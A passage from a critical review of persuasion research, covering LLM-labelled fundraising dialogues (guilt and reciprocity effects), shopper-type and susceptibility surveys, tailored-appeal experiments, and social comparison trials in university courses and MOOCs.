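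The team labelled 10,600 turns, each being everything a persuader typed before the other person replied. They gave each turn one label, even if it contained several appeals.

Three openly available language models labelled the turns independently: Qwen3 from Alibaba, Mistral-Small-3.2 from Mistral AI and Phi-4 from Microsoft. Each received the turn to be labelled, up to five earlier turns and the definitions, then assigned the turn a category and a strategy within it. The main results use Qwen3's labels, and the other two models' labels serve as a check.

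The three models chose the same strategy for only 34.1% of turns and the same category for 47.5%. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.38 to 0.54 for strategies, but was higher (0.66 to 0.75) for whether a turn was persuasion.

The checks against human judgement give little evidence of how accurate the guilt labels are. The comparison with the 2019 labels used only three broad classes, and Wang and colleagues had counted guilt as a kind of emotion appeal, so there was no separate human label for guilt to compare with. An expert also reviewed 100 turns and accepted Qwen's label for 84 of them. But the expert was confirming labels already assigned, which makes agreement easier, and the sample averaged only about two turns per label.

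The corpus also has too few examples of some strategies to test them. Qwen found only two turns that used scarcity, seven that used authority and 11 that used liking, which are three of Cialdini's six principles, though credibility appeals, a close relative of authority, were common. The people asking strangers for 30 cents were mostly polite and almost never used threats or other pressure.

### Why the categories explain so little

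Petrova and colleagues first tested whether conversations containing a given category of strategy ended in a donation more or less often than those without it. After a Bonferroni correction for 11 tests, no category made a significant difference. They then put the nine most common categories together in one logistic regression, which gave a pseudo R² of about 0.015.

This measure, due to the economist Daniel McFadden, compares two sets of predictions. The baseline gives every conversation the same chance of a donation, here 53.6%. The regression adjusts that chance according to the strategies used. Each is scored by its log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to what actually happened, and

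pseudo R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the regression ÷ log-likelihood of the baseline).

A pseudo R² of 0 means that the strategies add nothing to the prediction, and 1 means perfect prediction. In this corpus, the baseline gives the actual outcome an average probability of 50.1% (geometric mean). Adding the strategies, with a pseudo R² of 0.015, raises that to about 50.7%. Knowing which categories a persuader used is therefore almost useless for predicting whether the other person gave.

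This result doesn't show that strategies have no effect. The average conversation contained 4.4 of them, and 72% of conversations contained at least one appeal to norms, morality or values, so the regression had little variation to measure. The categories also combine very different appeals. Guilt accounts for only 129 of the 1,331 turns in the moral category, so milder appeals to values would mask any harm it did.

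### Guilt and reciprocity in counts

The team next tested the 22 individual strategies that occurred in at least 20 conversations. With 22 tests, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below about 0.0023. They also used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, while Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm. Guilt and reciprocity were significant under both corrections. Commitment was borderline, with a Bonferroni-corrected p-value of 0.049.

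The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Conversations | Gave | Did not give | Share who gave | Odds of giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With guilt | 34 | 70 | 32.7% | 0.49 |
| Without guilt | 511 | 402 | 56.0% | 1.27 |
| With reciprocity | 52 | 20 | 72.2% | 2.60 |
| Without reciprocity | 493 | 452 | 52.2% | 1.09 |

The odds ratio for guilt is 0.49 divided by 1.27, or about 0.38. For reciprocity it is 2.60 divided by 1.09, or about 2.4. The gaps are 23 percentage points against guilt and 20 in favour of reciprocity.

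Petrova and colleagues then fitted a regression with both strategies and the persuadee's average sentiment and average interest. The odds ratio for guilt rose to 0.60 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.95). Starting from a donation rate of 56%, that ratio would mean a rate of about 43%, so the gap shrinks from 23 points to about 13. The odds ratio for reciprocity barely changed, at 2.41 (1.38 to 4.20).

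The 0.60 estimate is closer to the truth if persuaders used guilt on people who were already unreceptive to the request, and 0.38 is closer if guilt made them unreceptive. We can't tell which happened from averages over the whole conversation. Even 0.60 may overstate the harm, because adjusting for a language model's rough rating of someone's mood removes only part of the bias. The team also picked these four predictors because they had looked strongest in the earlier tests, which tends to make the results look stronger than they are.

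The steadiness of the reciprocity figure is weak reassurance, because a persuadee who agrees halfway through and then hears an offer to match the donation may have sounded only averagely interested overall. Petrova and colleagues' example of reciprocity opens with "That's great!", so the persuader was apparently responding to good news. The size of the gap also depends on which model labelled the conversations. It was 20 points with Qwen's labels, 10 with Phi-4's and 6 with Mistral's, and the 6-point gap was not significant.

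### Interest, and how much people gave

The persuadee's tone predicted donations better than any strategy did. Adding average sentiment and interest to the strategy categories raised the pseudo R² from 0.015 to 0.082. In the smaller regression, the odds ratios were 3.94 for sentiment and 2.77 for interest, but these are for a one-point change on scales that span only two points. Donors and non-donors differed by 0.17 points in sentiment and 0.15 in interest, which corresponds to odds ratios of about 1.26 and 1.17.

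Interest unsurprisingly predicts giving, because the language model counted willingness to donate as part of interest. Someone who types that they would be glad to give a little is expressing interest, but is also more or less saying that they will donate.

Among those who gave, neither interest (r = −0.001) nor sentiment (r = 0.034) had a linear correlation with the amount. This is most likely because the maximum was supposed to be a small task payment, so an enthusiastic donor couldn't give much more than a lukewarm one. The recorded amounts are also unreliable, and a few extreme values can strongly affect an ordinary correlation. A rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values, showed a small association for sentiment (0.112) but still no significant one for interest (0.059).

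The donation amounts recorded in the dataset are a problem. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that they range from $0 to $700, but nobody earned $700 for the task. Across 1,017 conversations, a single $700 entry adds $0.69 to the mean, about twice the $0.35 average that Wang and colleagues published. Wang and colleagues presumably excluded or capped such entries, while the $2.17 average that Petrova and colleagues calculate probably includes at least some of them.

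*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) gives a third, even higher mean of $39.74, with a median of $0.25, for the 300 conversations with human labels. That mean implies a total of about $11,900, more than five times what Petrova and colleagues' average implies for all 1,017 conversations, so the two can't be averages of the same thing. Goodall and colleagues also count 220 of the 300 conversations as ending in a donation. By the 2019 counts, at most 212 persuadees could have given anything, because 148 promised and gave, and only 64 others made no promise.

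The higher figures may include sums that people promised in the conversation but never entered. They may also include the persuaders' gifts, since each conversation records donations by both people (Zeng, Dong and colleagues, 2025, *Generative Framework for Personalized Persuasion*).

For these reasons, whether someone gave is a much safer outcome to use than how much they gave. Petrova and colleagues report that the mean donation was $0.67 in conversations with guilt and $2.34 in the others, but one $700 entry in the second group would account for $0.77 of its mean. Attempts to predict the amount have also failed. Labruna and colleagues had language models score the persuaders' messages for six strategies, such as distraction and manipulative wording, and trained a small neural network to predict the donation from the scores. Its R² was −0.19, so it did worse than guessing the average for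 everyone. Language models that guessed the amount directly did even worse, because they sometimes guessed far too high.

### When people make up their minds

If most persuadees decide early, nothing the persuader says afterwards can have influenced that decision. Two studies have looked at how these conversations develop.

Jaipersaud and colleagues trained a linear probe on conversations written by GPT-4o to recognise successful persuasion, then applied it after each turn of the human conversations, which averaged about 20 turns, counting both speakers. The probe separated successes from failures best at the persuadee's messages in turns 8, 10 and 12. Earlier turns were mostly greetings and introductions. It was less accurate on later turns because people who had agreed went on to discuss logistics and say goodbye. In one failed conversation, its estimated chance of success rose when the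 two speakers wished each other a nice day.

The test set had too few failed conversations, so the team had GPT-4.1 write more. As a result, the probe was partly separating human successes from artificial failures. A separate check does support the probe's timing. GPT-4.1 read 100 of the human conversations and named the turn at which the persuadee was persuaded, and its answers clustered in the middle of the conversations. One of the researchers checked 26 of these answers and disagreed with four.

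By contrast, in DailyPersuasion, a collection of conversations written entirely by language models, the persuadee typically objected until the last turn or two and then gave in. Anyone who studies persuasion from artificial conversations would be misled about when people decide, and might conclude that persistence works.

Both results concern when a decision appears in the text. A persuadee may have decided to give as soon as the charity came up, but waited several turns for a natural moment to say so.

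Goodall and colleagues measured more broadly how far each person's words shaped the other's. They had a language model predict every message twice, once with the other speaker's recent messages visible and once with them hidden. They call the improvement in prediction semantic transfer entropy and measure it in bits per token (a token is a word or part of a word). Seeing the persuader's messages improved predictions of the persuadee's by 1.70 bits per token, which makes each token a little over three times as probable on average. Seeing the persuadee's messages improved predictions of the persuader's by only 0.05 bits. The improvement from seeing the persuader's messages was largest at the start of the conversation and fell towards the middle.

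This flow had no detectable relationship with donations (p = 0.84), although the doubtful donation counts make that result less reliable. Persuaders evidently steer the conversation much more easily than the decision. The lack of a relationship is still what one would expect, because raising the subject of a charity makes the reply more predictable whether it is yes or no.

### Did guilt cause refusals, or refusals cause guilt?

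Petrova and colleagues interpret the guilt result mainly as reactance, though they allow that reverse causation may contribute. In one of their examples, a persuader wrote that children were dying of hunger every minute and asked whether the other person didn't want to help stop it. Saying no makes a person look heartless, so the question could feel like pressure. The replies fit this reading. On a scale from −1 to +1, average sentiment was 0.02 after a guilt appeal, 0.37 after persuasive turns in general and 0.51 after reciprocity. About 27% of the replies to guilt were negative.

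But persuadees who were already reluctant before the guilt appeal would give the same replies. The released labels would let researchers compare each person's mood just before and just after the appeal, which would be more informative than the mood afterwards alone.

The position of the first guilt appeal is the most telling evidence:

| First guilt appeal | Conversations | Gave | Share who gave |
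|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 37 | 17 | 45.9% |
| Middle | 35 | 12 | 34.3% |
| Late | 32 | 5 | 15.6% |
| None | 913 | 511 | 56.0% |

Only late guilt differs significantly from no guilt after correction. But if people usually agree around the middle of a conversation, a persuader still pleading near the end is probably talking to someone who has refused or avoided answering, and who was unlikely to give anyway. Early guilt is a fairer test because persuaders had less time to sense resistance, and its result is only 10 points lower than with no guilt. With 37 conversations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26 points lower to 6 points higher, so early guilt may reduce giving substantially or not at all.

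Late pressure might do more damage because there is no time left to repair it, which would fit the reactance reading. But persuaders also had plenty of opportunity to react to reluctance. Jaipersaud and colleagues found that low agreeableness scores and high neuroticism scores already identified many of the failed conversations at turns 3 to 5. *Causal Discovery and Counterfactual Reasoning to Optimize Persuasive Dialogue Policies* (Zeng, Legaspi and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats the persuadee's moves as causes of the persuader's next strategy. In its example, a negative reaction to donating leads to a logical appeal. The study set out to use links in that direction, so its results are only weak evidence that the influence runs that way, but the assumption is natural for a conversation.

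The labelling could introduce the same problem in another way, because the language models received up to five earlier turns as context, including the persuadee's. "Don't you want to help?" sounds like encouragement after a friendly message but like guilt after a refusal. If the models used this context, they gave some turns the guilt label partly because the persuadee had already said no.

Petrova and colleagues stress that the guilt gap was about 23 points with all three sets of labels. But the models differed widely in which conversations they labelled as using guilt. Qwen flagged 104, Mistral 35 and Phi-4 36, and all three agreed on only 16. Six of those 16 ended in a donation (37.5%), as did 19 of the 63 that only Qwen flagged (30.2%), so the low rate isn't confined to the most blatant cases. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on how one particular model labels guilt.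 It doesn't help rule out reverse causation, because all three models labelled the same conversations, with the same outcomes, instructions and context.

Much of the 23-point gap therefore probably arose because persuaders turned to guilt when they were already failing, though guilt itself may have done modest harm. Fundraisers have no reason to use guilt based on these data, but those who stop using it shouldn't expect donations in those conversations to rise from 33% to 56%.

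## Surveys and a shopping game: which shoppers respond to which appeal

The fundraisers in PersuasionForGood could switch appeals whenever the other person sounded reluctant, which makes it hard to tell what any appeal achieved. A survey avoids this problem because nobody is trying to persuade the respondents. Researchers ask people what kind of shopper they are and how they usually respond to experts, favours or shortages, then look for links between the answers. But the results only show how people think they respond.

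### Four motives and six principles

Adaji, Oyibo and Vassileva (2020), in *E-Commerce Shopping Motivation and the Influence of Persuasive Strategies*, surveyed 226 online shoppers and asked them to answer with groceries in mind. Seventeen questions covered their reasons for shopping online, based on four types of shopper that two marketing researchers proposed in 2004. Convenience shoppers want to save time and effort. Store-oriented shoppers like social contact and want their goods immediately. Variety seekers compare many shops and brands. Balanced buyers also look up information online, but differ from variety seekers in how far they plan their purchases. Another 32 questions measured susceptibility to Cialdini's six principles.

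The team scored everyone on all four shopper types, so the same person could score high as both a convenience shopper and a variety seeker. The team then used a path model, which combines the answers to related questions into scores and estimates how strongly each shopper type goes with each kind of susceptibility, holding the other three types constant. A path coefficient of 0.3 means that people who score one standard deviation higher on the shopper type tend to score 0.3 standard deviations higher on the susceptibility.

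| Shopper type | Authority | Commitment | Consensus | Liking | Reciprocity | Scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience | 0.19† | 0.20† | 0.14 | 0.24† | 0.26‡ | 0.30† |
| Store-oriented | 0.14† | 0.08 | 0.28‡ | 0.20† | 0.11 | 0.21† |
| Variety seeker | 0.26† | 0.15 | 0.21‡ | 0.24† | 0.17† | 0.17 |
| Balanced buyer | 0.12 | 0.33‡ | −0.08 | −0.06 | 0.13 | −0.05 |

† p < 0.05; ‡ p < 0.001

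Adaji and colleagues emphasise the largest number in each row. By that measure, scarcity suits convenience shoppers, consensus suits store-oriented shoppers, authority suits variety seekers and commitment suits balanced buyers. They find most of these pairs unsurprising. Variety seekers, for instance, probably see many expert reviews while comparing products.

The pairs are less distinct than this suggests. For variety seekers, authority (0.26) is barely ahead of liking (0.24), and the team didn't test whether the top strategy in each row was significantly stronger than the next. With 24 coefficients, a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below about 0.002. Commitment for balanced buyers and consensus for store-oriented shoppers would pass, but scarcity for convenience shoppers would not, and authority for variety seekers might not. The best-supported link for convenience shoppers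 is with reciprocity, and for variety seekers it is with consensus.

Shopper type also leaves most of the differences between people unexplained. The published coefficients and correlations imply that the four scores together account for about 14% of the variation in susceptibility to consensus or scarcity, and about 25% of the variation in susceptibility to commitment. Adaji and colleagues suggest that a shop could infer a customer's type from their clicks and choose its messages accordingly. That would add another source of error, because the shop would have to guess the customer's type before using it to guess their susceptibility.

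### Does the questionnaire predict behaviour?

Some of these links may arise because the two sets of questions ask about much the same thing. *Exploring susceptibility measures to persuasion* (2020) reprints the susceptibility statements, which include "When I make plans I commit to them by writing them down" for commitment and "It is important to me to fit in" for consensus. People who shop for social contact would be likely to agree with the consensus statement. The commitment result is harder to interpret, because Adaji and colleagues describe balanced buyers as planning ahead in one passage and as prone to impulse purchases in another. If balanced buyers do plan ahead, the coefficient of 0.33 may only mean that planners say they stick to plans.

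People also differ in how readily they agree with statements of any kind. Someone who tends to tick 6 or 7 will look both highly motivated and highly susceptible. This would produce small positive coefficients throughout the table, and 21 of the 24 are positive.

*Exploring susceptibility measures to persuasion* gave the same 32 statements, plus ten about shared identity, to 302 people on Mechanical Turk. The statements about liking and authority didn't form stable, separate scales. This casts some doubt on the authority result for variety seekers, although the scales had passed Adaji and colleagues' own checks. Participants then saw one of seven randomly assigned messages inviting them to take an optional personality test. About 53% took it, and in general they had not scored significantly higher on the relevant susceptibility scale than those who declined. But only about 30 people saw the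 scarcity message and 57 the reciprocity one, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

A trial on snacking gives the questionnaire better support. In *Adaptive persuasive systems*, Kaptein, De Ruyter and colleagues (2012) developed the questionnaire with 215 people, then sent another 73 people text messages over two weeks encouraging them to snack less. Snacking fell more among people whose messages matched their questionnaire scores than among those who received random or deliberately mismatched messages. The mismatched group is a good comparison because its members also received persuasive appeals. But the 73 people were split into at least three groups, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

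Researchers often ask people how persuasive they find a message instead of measuring what they do. Thomas, Masthoff and Oren (2019) explain in *Can I Influence You?* that real behaviour also depends on other things, such as the weather, and that some experiments would be unethical. But what people say may differ from what they do. In *Actual Persuasiveness*, Ciocarlan, Masthoff and Oren had 130 people play a text adventure and choose which of seven characters to help. Each character represented a different persuasion principle. In the first round, 44 players helped the character who had once done them a favour, 30 helped one they admired, and only seven helped the one the king favoured. The researchers contrast this with an earlier study in which people rated messages based on authority and liking as the most persuasive.

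This doesn't show that people misjudge what persuades them, because the two studies also used different messages for different purposes, such as a fictional king asking for a favour and a doctor recommending vegetables. Players also had to help someone, so their choices show how the seven reasons rank, but not whether any would persuade someone who could refuse.

### Involvement in a shopping game

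Adaji, Kiron and Vassileva (2020) also built a game, ShopRight, which they describe in *Evaluating the Susceptibility of E-commerce Shoppers to Persuasive Strategies*. It simulates a grocery shop and displays a persuasive message with the healthiest product in each aisle. They recruited 187 people to play at least three rounds. The game records choices instead of opinions, but the groceries are imaginary. Later experiments with AI shopping assistants, such as *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), let people choose a product they would really receive.

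Giannelli's University of Saskatchewan article, *USask game teaches healthy eating to online shoppers*, reports that Adaji tested the game on more than 300 people and that three-quarters responded to at least one message by buying healthy food. The messages may not fully explain that result, because players had many opportunities to do so. Someone who saw ten messages and had a 13% chance of picking the healthy product each time, even without being persuaded, would have a 75% chance of picking it at least once. Players also earned more points for healthier baskets, which gave them a reason to choose those products regardless of the messages.

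Giannelli also reports that messages tailored to the player were twice as effective as plain information about healthy eating, according to surveys before and after the game. This comparison doesn't show how much the tailoring itself helped, because only the tailored messages contained a persuasive appeal. Measuring that would require a group that received badly matched appeals, as in the snacking trial.

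Adaji, Kiron and Vassileva (2021), in *Level of Involvement and the Influence of Persuasive Strategies in E-commerce*, also used a game, but studied shoppers' involvement rather than their motives. Highly involved shoppers responded to more authority messages than any other kind, while less involved shoppers responded most to commitment messages. According to the abstract, these are preliminary results from work in progress. It doesn't give the number of players or the size of the differences.

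The authority result can fit the elaboration likelihood model, even though the uninvolved students in Petty's 1981 experiment relied on the source's expertise, which might suggest that authority works best on shoppers who don't much care what they buy. Involved shoppers can also treat expertise as evidence. In Giannelli's example from ShopRight, the health ministry recommends a food for its nutritional value. An involved shopper could think carefully about that and reasonably conclude that the ministry knows more about nutrition than they do.

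The result may not contradict the simple reading of the model, because it only ranks the strategies within each group. Suppose involved shoppers follow 30% of authority messages and 20% of commitment messages, while uninvolved shoppers follow 40% and 50%. Authority then ranks first among the involved and commitment first among the uninvolved, as in the study. Yet authority still works better on the uninvolved than on the involved, as the simple reading predicts.

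A proper test would vary the reason as well as the source. Some players would see the ministry recommend a cereal for its fibre, and others would see it recommend the same cereal for its cheerful box. If involved shoppers are thinking about the message, the poor reason should put them off much more than it puts off uninvolved shoppers. Without such a comparison, either result is consistent with the model.

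Another result is a reason for caution about the whole pattern. Highly involved players bought healthier food for themselves and for a child than for a partner, while less involved players bought healthier food for a partner than for themselves. Neither Cialdini's principles nor the elaboration likelihood model obviously explains this. It may be a real effect of whom people are shopping for, or chance.

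### One appeal, different reactions

Researchers who use shopper types or involvement try to predict individual differences from a general trait. Another approach is to show each person several appeals and see how they react. Maurits Kaptein, who had also worked on the snacking trial, and a co-author did this in two experiments published in 2012.

In the first, 179 students rated 14 science-fiction novels online. Each novel came with a reason for its selection, such as "Over a million copies sold!" for consensus, and some reasons were neutral. On average, consensus and authority raised the ratings, while scarcity had no significant effect. But the estimated effect of consensus was negative for 41% of the students, and significantly negative for 23 of the 179 (13%). If consensus had no effect on anyone, only about four or five students would show a significantly negative effect by chance.

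The 41% is probably too high, as the researchers acknowledge, because a student's mood or tiredness during the session could affect the estimates. Taste in novels could also affect them, since the main analysis used only two books per strategy for each student, plus two with neutral messages. A student who disliked the plots of the two "popular" novels would appear to be put off by popularity.

The second experiment addressed part of this problem. Seventy students visited a mock online bookshop in three sessions about a week apart and rated 18 books, six for each strategy, with books and messages paired at random. Students still differed in which strategy went with their highest ratings, so the differences weren't just due to passing moods. However, this experiment had no neutral messages, so it could show that a student preferred expert recommendations to bestsellers, but not that either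 kind of message did worse than a neutral one.

Fifty-five players of the text adventure returned after a week, which allows a rough check on whether susceptibility is stable. The correlations between their first and second rankings of each principle ranged from 0.35 to 0.66. Correlations of that size allow for considerable change in people's rankings, although Ciocarlan and colleagues conclude that susceptibility remains constant.

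In the book experiments, personality, need for cognition, age and gender explained only part of the variation. This is a problem for any scheme that chooses an appeal from a short profile, including the four shopper types. *Personalizing persuasive technologies*, a 2015 paper by Kaptein and others, distinguishes profiles based on questionnaires from those based on observed behaviour. Using observed behaviour avoids asking people to judge themselves, but the seller must first try several appeals on each customer, and some may put that customer off.

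### Combining appeals

*Combining multiple influence strategies to increase consumer compliance* (Kaptein and Duplinsky, 2013) found in three studies no benefit from using several appeals at once, as a seller might do when they don't know which one suits a customer.

In the first study, 44 students imagined they had survived a plane crash in northern Canada and ranked 12 salvaged items by importance. They then all received the same advice on improving their ranking, but it was labelled as coming from an Arctic survival expert, successful fellow students, or both. The researchers measured how far the students moved the items towards the suggested positions, up to a maximum of 28 places.

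| Source of the advice | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Expert or doctor alone | 23.6 | 19.5 |
| Fellow students alone | 9.3 | 18.5 |
| Both, mostly agreeing | 16.8 | 21.1 |
| Both, mostly disagreeing | 17.6 | 12.3 |

The expert alone did best, and adding the students' support seemed to weaken the advice. Kaptein and Duplinsky suggest that the weaker source made the stronger one less credible, or that a second source made people stop and think. But each group had only 10 to 12 members. Kaptein and Duplinsky also describe their comparisons as Bonferroni-corrected, yet the p-values for the expert's lead over the two combined groups (0.046 and 0.032) match an uncorrected test. With six comparisons, neither difference would be significant after correction.

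The expert also had an unusual advantage, because 144 of 145 students in a trial run preferred the expert's advice to that of other students. For the second study, with 48 new students, the researchers replaced the expert with a doctor, who was about as popular as the fellow students. This time, two agreeing sources scored slightly higher than either alone, but not significantly. The 95% confidence interval for their lead over the doctor runs from about −4 to +8 places, so a substantial benefit is still possible. When the two sources disagreed, they did clearly worse than when they agreed.

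In the third, much larger study, Kaptein and Duplinsky ran six Google search advertisements inviting people to take part in a study. Three each made one appeal: that hundreds of people had already taken part, that a professor recommended it, or that only 18 hours remained. The other three combined all these appeals in one short text, in different orders. People clicked on 0.36% of the single-appeal advertisements they saw and 0.18% of the combined ones.

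That difference is far too large to be chance, but the comparison was not entirely fair. The researchers meant to show each advertisement equally often, but one of the combined versions got about 65,000 views and the others got between 21,000 and 37,000. That version also had the lowest click rate, 0.14%. Without it, the combined rate rises to 0.23%, close to the 0.25% for the professor alone. The best single appeal, the one about previous participants, still got about twice as many clicks. So adding two weaker appeals to a good one probably reduced clicks, though the cramped wording may have been partly to blame.

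Single appeals also helped only with the first steps. Visitors who clicked were asked to rate up to 200 pictures, a deliberately tedious task. Those who came from single-appeal advertisements were more likely to start, but people who rated at least one picture rated similar numbers on average, about 17 for single appeals and 18 for combined ones. An advertisement also has to fit every appeal into a line or two, whereas a conversation can introduce them one at a time. A combined strategy later did best in a randomised test with chatbots.

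## Social comparison, competition and rewards in university and online courses

Students have more at stake than players of a shopping game, because they can fail if they neglect their coursework. Courses also suit randomised trials, because the software can show different messages to different students for weeks and record what they do next. Most of the appeals researchers have tried this way show students how they compare with classmates. The main difficulty is that software records clicks much more easily than learning, and students can click a lot without learning much.

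### Three charts of classmates' grades

Orji (2018), in *Data Analytics and Persuasive Technology to Promote Students’ Engagement and Learning*, describes a trial in a biology course with 643 students at the University of Saskatchewan. Orji and Julita Vassileva turned three strategies into charts of classmates' grades. The charts appeared for the last six weeks of term, alongside the weekly study advice students already received online. Another 148 students saw no chart.

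| Strategy | What the student saw | Students | Clicks on the chart per week | Rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social comparison | Own grades, the class average and five classmates with higher grades | 265 | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| Social learning | How many students fell into each grade range | 194 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Competition | A leaderboard of the top ten, plus the student | 36 | 16.3 | 4.3 |

Clicks here include moving the mouse over the chart. Classmates appeared under made-up initials. On the leaderboard, a student outside the top ten always appeared in eleventh place, even if they were really 90th. Orji hid the true rank to avoid discouraging people. The term "social learning", which means learning by watching others, fits the chart only loosely, because the chart showed what classmates scored but not how they studied.

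Before the trial, 220 students filled in a questionnaire about their susceptibility to the three strategies. On a nine-point scale, they averaged 5.6 for both competition and social comparison and 5.0 for social learning, with no significant difference between men and women. In the trial, Orji tried to give each student who had answered the questionnaire the strategy that suited them best, and assigned the other students mostly at random. But only students with high predicted grades could get the leaderboard, because losing a competition might have discouraged weaker students.

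These choices were considerate, but they make the results hard to interpret. No one in the control group had answered the questionnaire, whereas many of the students with charts had volunteered to answer it and were probably keener to begin with. Orji also analysed only the 228 students who gave permission at the end of term, and 39% of the students with charts did so, compared with 24% of those without.

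### Clicks on a chart and work in the course

To see whether the charts made students work more, Orji looked at their use of an online textbook with exercises. Students with charts went from about 20 logins a week before the charts appeared to about 170 afterward. That would be 24 logins a day, so the two figures probably weren't calculated in the same way. The charts also appeared just after the midterm exam, when a bad result might have made anyone work harder.

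Orji recognised the problem with the exam, and reports that students with charts used the textbook more than the control group did. But the published statistics almost certainly don't measure that difference. They imply that having a chart accounted for about 95% of the variation in the textbook's own engagement score, which isn't possible given how much the scores varied among students with charts. The statistics more likely measure how much activity rose between the two halves of term, and the control group's activity may have risen too. The trial is therefore poor evidence that the charts led anyone to study more biology.

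Students with charts did open their weekly advice more often than the control group. But the chart appeared with the advice, so some of them were opening it to look at the chart.

No strategy was clearly the best, and the three groups did not differ significantly in their use of the textbook. The leaderboard got about twice as many clicks as the other charts, but its users were strong students, many of whom had said they liked competition, and it had the lowest average rating. Only the social comparison chart was rated clearly above 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale, though Orji describes all three charts as significantly persuasive because their ratings were above 3.5.

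Matching the chart to the student had similarly mixed results. Students with a matched chart clicked on it more than students who got one at random (10.3 times a week against 8.0) and rated it higher (4.8 against 4.2), but they didn't use the textbook significantly more. Only students who had answered the questionnaire could get a matched chart, so the extra clicks may reflect their general willingness to take part rather than the matching.

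Among 628 students in a course that used the same three kinds of chart, those who increased their use of the learning materials more tended to get better final grades. This doesn't show that the charts improved grades, because conscientious students would produce the same correlation without them. One student in the biology trial commented, "I don't know how to study". A chart can show that student that others are doing better, but not how to improve.

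### Classmates slightly ahead and far ahead

Larger trials have taken place in massive open online courses, or MOOCs, which are free or cheap and open to anyone, though most people who enrol drop out. *Follow the Successful Crowd* (Davis, Jivet and colleagues, 2017) describes randomised trials in four MOOCs at Delft University of Technology. From the third week, half the students in three of the courses saw a chart comparing six of their study habits with those of the average student who had previously passed the course. The habits included how many quiz questions they attempted and how long before the deadline they submitted their answers.

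Across these three courses, which covered drinking water, sewage and responsible innovation, 18.9% of active students with the chart passed, compared with 15.5% of those without it. The odds ratio is about 1.27, and roughly 30 students would have to see the chart for one more to pass. The benefit is modest, but showing the chart to another student costs almost nothing. In the fourth course, on calculus, more students also passed with the chart, but the difference was not significant.

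Passing is a much better outcome measure than clicking because it required correct quiz answers. But the chart seems to have worked mainly by getting students to hand in more quizzes. In the drinking water course, students with the chart attempted an average of 4.7 quiz questions, compared with 4.2 for those without it, but spent about the same time on the site and watching videos. Some students who passed because of the chart may already have known enough to pass.

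The trials also don't show that comparison caused the gain. The chart showed students their own habits as well as those of successful students, while the control group could see only their points. Students may have responded to the record of their own work, or to a weekly nudge of any kind. A third group who saw a chart of only their own habits would have settled this.

*Social comparison in learning analytics dashboard* describes two randomised trials in university courses that also compared students with classmates they could hope to match. A display showed each student's current and predicted results beside those of classmates aiming for a similar grade, most of whom were doing slightly better. Students who had the display reported more extrinsic motivation (working for a grade or some other external reward) and got better results in the course.

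Comparison with much better classmates can harm students. Rogers and Feller (2016), in *Discouraged by Peer Excellence*, studied 5,740 students in a MOOC who wrote an essay and then had to mark at least three by classmates. The software assigned the essays at random, so strong and weak students were equally likely to receive excellent ones. About 68% of students who read average essays earned a certificate, compared with 45% of the 100 students who read the very best sets of essays.

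This gap of 23 percentage points is larger than the 18-point gap between students who wrote a perfect essay themselves and those who wrote an average one. It is also the most dramatic way to present the data. Among the fifth of students who read the best essays, 64% earned a certificate, only four points below everyone else, and the 100 students at the extreme accounted for roughly half of that shortfall. With only 100 students, the 45% figure could easily be off by ten points. The paper's subtitle refers to quitting, but a certificate required a final grade of 85, which was about the average, so some students may have continued the course and narrowly missed the grade.

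Still, the assignment was random and the harm at the top was too large to put down to chance. Rogers and Feller then ran an experiment with 361 people on Mechanical Turk to find out why. Participants wrote a short essay, read either two excellent essays or two poor ones, and could then write another for a possible bonus. After reading excellent essays, 27% wrote another, compared with 43% after poor ones. Those who read excellent essays felt less able to write something as good, and this loss of confidence statistically accounted for the effect. No group read average essays, so the poor ones may have encouraged people, though that seems less likely because poor essays made no difference to students in the MOOC.

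The simplest explanation for these trials' differing results is that comparison helps when students think they can catch up. Students who learn that successful students submit their quizzes earlier can do the same with their next quiz, but they can't quickly learn to match a brilliant essay. Rogers and Feller add that people tend to mistake the excellent work they see for typical work. They suggest showing essays of mixed quality or telling students when an essay is exceptional. But the trials differed in many other ways, and none of them compared easy-to-match and hard-to-match examples within the same course.

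Even well-chosen comparisons probably have limited effects. The Decision Lab's *Keeping Up with the Neighbors* summarises a review of trials in areas such as health, climate and productivity. The review found that social comparison changes behaviour over a few months, but only slightly on average.

### Which students benefit

Rogers and Feller found no sign in either study that the discouraging effect of excellent classmates depended on how well a person wrote, although they had expected mainly weaker students to be discouraged. Their samples were too small to settle the question. In the MOOC, they could have detected a difference between strong and weak writers only if it was about as large as the average effect itself.

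Davis and colleagues conclude that their chart helped only highly educated students. In the first three courses, the average final grade of students with a university degree rose from 16.3 to 19.5 out of 100. The average for the other students went from 14.4 to 13.6, which was not a significant change. This result would be unwelcome, because the team designed the chart for people who struggle to organise their own studies.

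Degree holders may well have made better use of the chart, but the evidence that nobody else benefits is thin. A significant effect in one group and not in another doesn't establish that the groups differ, especially when the second group is about a third of the size. In the calculus course, the team tested for a difference and found that education didn't change the effect. The two education groups also add up to 4,960 people, though the same three courses had only 4,360 active students.

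Results in the calculus trial may also be linked to engagement. The charts came with a short text that either encouraged students personally ("Always push yourself to be successful") or appealed to their loyalty ("Please don't let us down now"). Neither text had a significant effect in the preregistered tests. The team then looked only at students who had spent at least an hour a week on the course. Among them, 19.9% passed with the personal encouragement and 12.8% without any chart.

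The hour-a-week requirement counted time after the messages had begun, so the messages themselves may have affected who met it. A fairer test would divide students by their activity in the first two weeks, before anyone saw a chart. It is plausible, though, that a message can help only people who are still there to read it.

People's habit of comparing themselves with others may matter more than their ability alone. *When being worse helps* (2016) reports two experiments in which people worked with a learning partner, and some of them could see what the partner knew. Less knowledgeable learners who tended to compare themselves with others participated more and learned more when they could see that the partner knew more. The gap may not have discouraged them because the partner was there to answer their questions. Seeing what the partner knew also helped learners ask about things the partner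 understood, so it gave them useful information as well as a reason to try harder.

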